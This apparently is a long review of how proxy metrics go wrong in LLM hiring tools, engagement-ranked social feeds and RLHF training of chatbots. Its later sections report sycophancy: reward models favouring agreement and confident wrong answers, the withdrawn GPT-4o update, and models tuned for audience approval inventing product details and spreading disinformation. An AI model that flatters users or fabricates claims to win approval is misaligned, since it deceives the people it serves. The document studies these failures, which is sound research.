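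| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 | 0.324 |

The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.742 means that a randomly chosen score for the inclusive wording would be higher than one for the fit-oriented wording about 87% of the time, counting each tie as half.

White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret the larger falls in non-White candidates' scores as a penalty. Those scores fell further mostly because the inclusive advertisements had raised them so much. The models were also rating how well the job suited the candidate, and a sensible adviser might steer a Black candidate away from a firm that wants people to "mirror" its existing culture. The averages hide one clear exception, the Mistral model, which rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under the fit-oriented wording.

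In another experiment, the models played the job seeker and rated their own interest. The fit-oriented wording reduced interest by 0.73 points when the prompt didn't specify a race, compared with 0.68 for White personas, 1.08 for Asian American, 1.25 for Hispanic American and 1.60 for Black personas. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the explicit label was the main cause of the differences between groups. They did not repeat this check for the recruiter role, and they acknowledge that such bare profiles probably exaggerate the effects. A screening tool may never receive such a label, although the Singapore results suggest it could often infer one.

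They also tested 40 advertisements for gender bias. Female candidates averaged 6.72 for advertisements with forceful, competitive language and 7.53 for those with warm, cooperative language, an effect size of 0.309. The difference for men was 0.26 points and not statistically significant. Hiding the job titles left most of the gap for women in place, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi take as evidence that the wording caused it. However, the forceful advertisements were for jobs such as regional director and the warm ones for jobs such as early childhood assistant. The descriptions often make the job obvious without a title, so stereotypes about the jobs could explain part of the result.

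### CVs written by the model that judges them

Applicants can also get a language model to write their CVs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common. Several models each wrote a new summary paragraph for every CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the CV.

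Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% among the larger models after controlling for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing. Each figure is the difference between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

The models' summaries might have been better in ways the controls missed. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people to compare samples of the summaries. The three models in this check consistently chose their own versions even where people preferred the human ones.

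"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name. In the raw comparisons, both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over GPT-4o's more often than not. A shared preference for a certain machine-written style would explain much of this, and would put applicants who write without help at the same disadvantage.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the advantage of writing a CV with the same model the employer uses. In each run, a model shortlisted four of ten CVs, with a human version and a machine version for each of five candidates. Candidates who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was greatest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

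This gives applicants a clear opportunity for metric arbitrage. An employer can reduce the reward for doing so, but probably can't eliminate that reward. Telling the judges to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and that of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the figures to 30% and 23%, though votes from weaker models could also make the panel worse at recognising a good CV.

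### The same questions in two countries

Employers may learn more from an interview than from a CV. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that AI interview reports are especially informative for early-career technical jobs, where CVs are weak evidence. But a model's interview scores may also depend on how applicants speak.

For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland to record answers to common interview questions. They transcribed the recordings, removed names and places, and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash score the 194 usable transcripts from 1 to 5. Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Only GPT-4o gave them lower scores for self-promotion. Median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian group and between 2.75 and 3.25 for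 the UK and Ireland group.

Sentence length, vocabulary and readability explained some of the variation, but after controlling for these, the British group still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling. The gap may not be bias, because all the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more experience to talk about. Without an independent judgement of the answers, the study can't separate a preference for British English from a correct assessment of better stories.

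Rao and colleagues also inserted names that suggested different genders, castes and regions into 50 of the Indian transcripts, which had no robust effect on GPT-4o's scores. Other studies show why employers shouldn't rely too much on that result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared CVs that differed only in the applicant's name and found that racial bias changed direction between generations of models. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that when models summarised CVs, the factual parts remained stable across names, while bias was concentrated in the evaluative wording. A model that passes a test with names may still respond to hobbies or accents, and a later model may fail the same test.

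### Tools in actual use

The audits of CVs, advertisements and interviews all used general-purpose models that followed a prompt. They show that these models can respond to signals with little or no relevance to the job, but not whether a deployed tool trained on an employer's own records of who fitted in would do the same. That would depend on how the employer had labelled its past hires.

Amazon built the best-known tool trained on a company's own hiring data, then abandoned it. According to Rao and colleagues, the model penalised CVs containing terms such as "women's chess club" because most of the people hired in its training data were men.

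*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides rarer evidence, from a product that many employers used in hiring. The product, made by pymetrics, assessed applicants and recommended some of them, and employers typically rejected the rest. At 10.62% of positions, the recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning that Black applicants were recommended at a substantially lower rate than another group. Because Black applicants applied to these positions relatively often, 25.87% of their applications went to a model with such an effect, and 30.70% of Black applicants encountered at least one such model. These figures don't identify the signals that caused the disparities or show whether cultural fit played any part.

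An employer can also use a reasonable tool in a bad process, so *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency instead of testing one algorithm on its own. Suppliers' assurances are a poor substitute for such studies. A 2020 review by Raghavan and colleagues found that 18 suppliers of hiring assessments varied greatly in how they validated their products and checked them for adverse impact.

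### Legal duties

American discrimination law applies to hiring decisions whether or not software makes them. In 2023 guidance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission referred to the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if 50% of the majority group pass a selection stage, a pass rate below 40% for a protected group counts as initial evidence of adverse impact. The employer then must show that its criterion is job-related.

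New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes a case against the software company Workday as the first federal class action to challenge such tools under existing discrimination law. In December 2026 the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said that courts were letting claims against suppliers proceed, but that this did not release employers from responsibility (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026). *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California's regulators are also paying closer attention.

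The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. From 2 August 2026, employers must check such systems for bias, keep technical records and involve a qualified person in final decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026). But the European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so employers need to confirm which date applies to them.

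Human involvement may achieve less than lawmakers hope. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI. Even when its recommendations were moderately biased by race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

Comparing pass rates between groups also doesn't test whether a tool measures fit. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer has to defend the relevance of its criterion only after someone has found a disparity. A tool that favoured rowers could pass if rowing were equally common in every protected group. A tool that favoured applicants who use the same chatbot as the employer could also pass. Xu and colleagues say existing fairness audits do not directly address this bias.

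## Ranking feeds and videos for engagement

A social media feed scores thousands of posts when someone opens it, and what people do with those posts helps to train later versions of the system. Over a few years, this adds up to far more optimisation pressure than most employers could apply with a hiring tool, which may score each applicant only once.

### From predictions to a score

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code from its recommendation system, so outsiders can see in some detail how it ranks posts. According to X, the system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, and combines the predictions into one weighted score. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that the company added its working weights on 13 August 2026.

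*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted analysis of that release, goes through the steps. The system gathers a few thousand posts and makes about sixty predictions for each, including whether the user will like it, reply, copy its link or report it, and how many seconds the user will look at it. The score is

score = Σ *wₖ* × *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the prediction for action *k* and *wₖ* is its weight. After some adjustments, the system keeps the 50 best posts and shows 35. Video services work in a similar way. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, cite a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

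In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. Suppose, with invented predictions, that a user might see either a friend's holiday photo or a provocative claim about politics:

| | Holiday photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a reply weighs 5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Score if a reply weighs 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

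The claim ranks first at the actual weight of a reply. If someone at the company lowers that weight below 3.5, the photo ranks first, even though the user's tastes and the predictions haven't changed.

Negative weights can also reverse the order. In August, the prediction that a user would mark a post "not interested" had a weight of −43.2. If the user had a one in a thousand chance of marking the claim this way and no chance of marking the photo, the claim's score would fall from 0.18 to about 0.137, below the photo's 0.15. The weights for unwelcome reactions have to be large because such reactions are rare. They apply to predictions about one user, so a weight of −234 for reports does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

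The score also affects how many people see a post. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a reconstruction of X's ranking in which the number of views a post gets is proportional to its score, up to 50,000 views.

### Fishing for replies

The weights change often. In the first list of weights that Twitter published, in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts or 54 likes, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Social Media Today gives a later list that weighted a reply at 13.5, a like at 0.5 and watching at least half of a video at 0.005. By August 2026, the weight of a reply had fallen to 5.

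Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not include a prediction of whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this omission as a good thing, arguing that rewarding such pauses would spread trashy content that people can't help looking at but would never share. The August 2026 formula counts predicted viewing time at 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds adds as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

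When replies carry a high weight, authors can easily raise their scores by asking for them. Mick's late-2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that X has responded by labelling posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to its code, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of posts with the relevant label. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched on this final step.

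Users sometimes try to influence engagement scores too. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. In the paper's model, such campaigns can improve recommendations for people with unusual tastes. They also mean that a like doesn't always come from someone who enjoyed the post.

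### YouTube and Facebook change their counts

Platforms have replaced some of their own metrics after finding them inadequate. YouTube once favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it announced that recommendations and search would favour watch time, so that videos people watched would rank above those they opened and abandoned. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%.

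Misleading titles attract clicks more easily than watch time, but viewers can still regret the time they spend watching. Goodrow explained that YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos out of five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer such surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. These predictions are still a proxy for the goal, though a closer one than clicks.

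In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would stop concentrating on relevant content and try to help people have more "meaningful social interactions". He expected time on Facebook and some engagement metrics to fall. The company said it would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends, which it predicted from signals such as comments and shares. Angry arguments also attract comments. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal memos in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were using outrage to do well under the new system.

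### When "engagement" means the counts

Unlike Zuckerberg's phrase, "engagement" now often means only a count. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021) describes Twitter's ranked timeline as ordering posts by their predicted value to the user, then defines engagement as a like, reply, retweet or quote. Fedorova and colleagues use the word for actions such as likes, comments and views. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Netflix, defines it as the overall volume of consumption.

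These definitions are clear and do no harm within a technical paper. But if a product team adopts them, the wording of its goal already substitutes a count for engagement. Any rise in the count is then a rise in engagement by definition, so nobody can ask how well the count measures engagement.

### How more use can mean less value

Even a platform that aims only to make its users happy can misjudge what they want by studying what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because guests keep emptying it. The host would probably be right to refill a bowl of salad, but with crisps, some guests may want more while others may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

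In their model, a person views one item after another and has two sets of preferences. The considered preferences determine what the session is really worth. Each item is worth *v* on average, and the person gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, the person still wants more with probability *q*. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing.

The impulsive preferences can keep them there anyway. With probability *p*, an item is so moreish that the person goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. This gives

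expected value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the person wants, and the second covers the overrun. The overrun makes the session longer but reduces its value. If the expected value is negative, the person stays away.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without otherwise changing it:

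| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees the user's sessions grow by half before the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero value.

Suppose the platform instead makes its content interesting for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.833. The average session again grows from 5 items to 6, but its value rises from 2.5 to 3 instead of falling to 1.5. The platform can't tell from average session length alone which change it has made.

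Moreish content can also be better content. If *v* is 1.5 + 0.8*p*, value first rises with moreishness, reaching 3.5 at *p* = 0.5, when sessions last 6 items. It then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.86, when sessions last almost 11 items. A platform that stopped at 6 items would have benefited its users, like the feed in the earlier example that did best when it stopped partway.

The model treats considered preferences as the person's true ones, which is debatable, since people sometimes enjoy an evening they would never have planned. It also assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who always expects to scroll for five minutes and stays for an hour could keep coming back even though the visits aren't worth it to them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results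 are consistent with the model but don't show how much of a typical feed is content that people keep consuming but don't value on reflection.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read the tweets from both timelines in random order and answered questions about each tweet's tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

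The comparison with chronological order takes account of people's choices about whom to follow. If the engagement timeline is angrier, this can't simply be because they follow angry accounts. The table gives some of the differences from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
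| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But Milli and colleagues found that people wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the latest tweets, and wanted the political tweets it selected less. People felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the engagement-ranked tweets, but also happier. The researchers had expected only happiness to increase, because a pleasant feed should bring people back.

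They also simulated a third timeline by taking the roughly twenty different tweets each participant had rated and choosing the ten that the participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side barely changed. Ranking tweets this way could therefore make people's feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided.

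That drawback may not be inevitable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced the hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Nobody used the simulated timeline, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, whereas experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed the ranking for up to three months. Those experiments found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party, though they couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post.

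*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined the same gap among 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and respond as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but engaged with both about equally.

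The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news after giving it at most one coin, and excluded four who hadn't shown the gap. This selection also creates part of the difference in the results. The participants' accounts of the gap are more useful. One described liking a single conspiracy post and then receiving many more.

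Participants also put together a news feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person. Their feeds resembled an engagement-based ranking less than random feeds did, and the posts near the top came from more reliable sources. Unlike the simulated Twitter timeline, the feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. This doesn't contradict Milli and colleagues, because the participants were choosing for someone else from a deliberately balanced set. People may be more willing to recommend varied news than to read it themselves.

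Stated preferences are therefore proxies too. People may report what they think they ought to want, or may not know enough to choose what they do want. Two of the 20 participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. A quick rating can also be as impulsive as a click, which matters for chatbots that developers tune on user approval.

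### Netflix and the value of engagement metrics

Engagement metrics are still evidence of what people value. Twitter's users slightly preferred the engagement timeline overall, and in Kleinberg's model longer sessions mean happier users if *p* is zero and better content makes people want to stay longer. Some behaviours are better evidence than others. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) estimates how closely each behaviour tracks value to the user, which it calls "value-faithfulness", and uses this to set the behaviour's weight in the score. The best weight also depends on how accurately the system can predict the behaviour, because even a faithful behaviour is of little use if the predictions are noisy.

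Netflix provides the strongest recent evidence that better recommendations increase use. In a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million people from February to April 2025, the company gave one group of subscribers the improvements it was making to its recommendations and kept another group on the old version. Aridor and colleagues found that the improvements raised total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. The shift looks more like better matching of subscribers to titles than like pushing the same few addictive shows at everyone.

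Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how replacing Netflix's recommendation system altogether would affect viewing. They fitted a model to the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. In the model, viewing fell by 4% with the kind of algorithm Netflix had used ten years earlier, by 12% with recommendations of whatever was popular, and by 16% with random recommendations. They checked the model against a separate randomised experiment and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and observed shifts from one kind of title to another.

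They also broke down why people who are recommended a title are likelier to watch it than the average user who isn't. About 51% of the difference arose because these people were likelier to watch the title anyway. Good targeting explained much more of the rest than exposure alone, with 42% coming from recommending the title to people on whom a recommendation had an especially large effect and 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

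All of these results measure viewing. More viewing counts as a benefit only if we assume that people watch only what is worth their time, which Kleinberg and colleagues question. In Aridor and colleagues' own model, a recommendation makes people more likely to choose a title without changing its true value to them, so someone may watch a film that is slightly worse than whatever else they would have done. Aridor and colleagues accept that better recommendations could lower the average quality of the match between viewers and titles by drawing people to marginal ones.

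Retention is better evidence because people usually decide whether to keep paying when they aren't in the middle of an episode. That decision should reflect their considered preferences better than autoplay viewing does. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom work for Netflix, expect higher retention to reflect some gain for subscribers, but they decline to make precise claims about its value to them. They cite earlier research in which viewing and variety correlated strongly with long-term satisfaction and with whether subscribers stayed. Companies can also use past experiments to find short-term metrics that move with retention.

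Subscribers may stay because they forget to cancel or because someone else in the household wants the service. Even a deliberate renewal shows only that they prefer keeping the service to leaving. In Kleinberg's model, the user whose sessions are worth 0.5 comes back as reliably as the one whose sessions are worth 2.5.

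## Training language models on human approval

A chatbot writes a new answer to each request, and its developers want that answer to be helpful. They can't measure helpfulness directly, so they show people two answers, ask them to choose the one they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

Training on human approval works well when people can judge an answer on the spot, for instance by running the code it contains. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it works badly for questions about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer people want to hear often isn't the one that would serve them best. Someone who asks whether to resign in anger may like an encouraging answer and regret following it a month later. Developers collect the rating straight after the answer, so they seldom learn about the regret.

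### From comparisons to a reward

Training needs scores for far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore first train a reward model to predict which answer raters will choose. Many use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two rewards, *r*, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

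The developers then have the language model answer many prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. They usually add the penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The raters take no part in this second stage, so nobody corrects the reward model when it scores a new kind of answer wrongly.

The reward also hides disagreement among raters. If half prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, both answers get the same reward, even if one would help a particular user much more.

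Shapira and colleagues worked out when such comparisons produce a reward that favours sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief. They pair answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it, and for each pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, endorsements earn a higher average reward than corrections exactly when these log-odds are positive on average.

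Endorsements can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an endorsement to each of nine clumsy corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a tenth, excellent correction. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the first nine pairs and −4.60 for the last, averaging −0.09. The corrections therefore receive a slightly higher average reward, because the reward depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often it wins.

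Balancing the opinions in the data would not remove the bias towards agreement. Raters may prefer answers that agree with whoever is asking, so a dataset with users split evenly across a dispute can still teach a reward model to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in it.

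### What reward models favour

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Four were recent and close to the best available, and the fifth was an older one based on the DeBERTa model. The researchers used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a reward model had ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the right answer. The wordy answers averaged 477 words and the others fewer than 190. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually picked the right answer when it was the wordy one, because it was responding to length rather than to the mathematics.

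Several newer reward models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers. These models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. A language model trained against one of them could learn to leave out steps that a user needs.

Hedging also lowered an answer's reward. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong one. All five reward models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model against them would therefore tend to make it sound confident whether or not it was right.

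To test how often the reward model agreed with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that it had answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model gave that answer the highest score.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
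| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the first column of figures would be 0% and the second 100%. In about a quarter of cases, even the best model abandoned an answer it had ranked first because the user suggested something else. The AllenAI model almost always agreed with users who were right, but it also agreed with most of those who were wrong, so its high score in the second column is weak evidence of its accuracy.

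The reward models' choices in multiple-choice questions also varied by 2% to 28% depending on the position of the right answer.

The last bias concerned writing style. Fein and colleagues estimated how closely each answer resembled a language model's style by measuring how much more probable the answer was under that model than under a panel of others. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A familiar style can raise an answer's score for reasons unrelated to its content, as happened with the hiring tools that favoured machine-written CVs.

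These tests show which answers a reward model would encourage, but Fein and colleagues did not train language models to see which biases the models would pick up. They also used mostly questions with checkable answers, while raters have the most influence when a request has no single right answer.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a bias in the reward carries over to behaviour. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge a correct answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

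The reward models gave agreement a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Training on those prompts would push a language model towards agreeing when it should correct.

The researchers next divided the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had scored higher than those that didn't, and had a language model produce several answers to each. When they kept only the highest-scoring answer, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as their covariance theorem predicts. Part of this result is built in, since keeping the highest-scoring answer selects for whatever the reward model scores highly. But they had measured the gap in reward between the two kinds of answer using answers from a different language model, so the gap depended more on the prompt and the reward than on one model's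 phrasing.

A language model given full training on human feedback was also more sycophantic overall than its counterpart without that training. This can happen even though most prompts favoured correction, because the overall change also depends on the size of each gap and how much the starting model's answers vary.

Whether raters simply like flattery is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, examined three public datasets of human choices. An automated grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

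| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters in all three datasets preferred agreement, but only slightly, and often where it was appropriate. For valid factual claims, this preference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters are users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. How a developer recruits and instructs raters may therefore matter as much as any general human liking for flattery.

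A reward model may also learn to reward agreement in general even when raters judge every answer correctly. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, good answers will mostly agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not train models on the datasets to test it.

Sycophancy can also increase after training, when an assistant receives information about its user. One study tested 14 language models on messages from invented users, with or without a paragraph describing the user. Adding the user's description just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A description of someone else made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45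 points.

The models were also more likely to give in to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. When given no description, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from these users and 14.0% of messages from the most receptive ones. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are but not how often real users meet the problem.

### The GPT-4o update

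In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the user ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It gave no results from removing the changes one at a time,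 so its account does not show how much each contributed.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test appeared to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

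The A/B test was a weak check for this problem because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of accuracy would probably do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, so the failure did not come from an undefined goal. But no release test measured sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

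OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments with user profiles make such an effect more plausible, at least when the profile comes immediately before the user's message.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

OpenAI wanted approval as evidence of helpfulness, but companies and political campaigns may want it because it brings sales or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of tuning language models for this purpose.

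The researchers had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between pairs of messages and explained their choices. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, also on the audience's explanations. They then had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content.

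The table gives results for the version with explanations. A win rate of 50% would mean that the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against original | False content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
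| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in social media posts. The prompts included an instruction for the models to stay truthful, but in one sales pitch the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

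The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so an invented detail could persuade them without their noticing it was false. Inventing a feature is also easier than finding a better argument based on the product's real features.

The harm looks largest when El and Zou express it as a relative increase. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, or about three more posts in every hundred. In the abstract, El and Zou also pair some gains with harms from different runs. They list a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7% in the run with the 6.3% gain.

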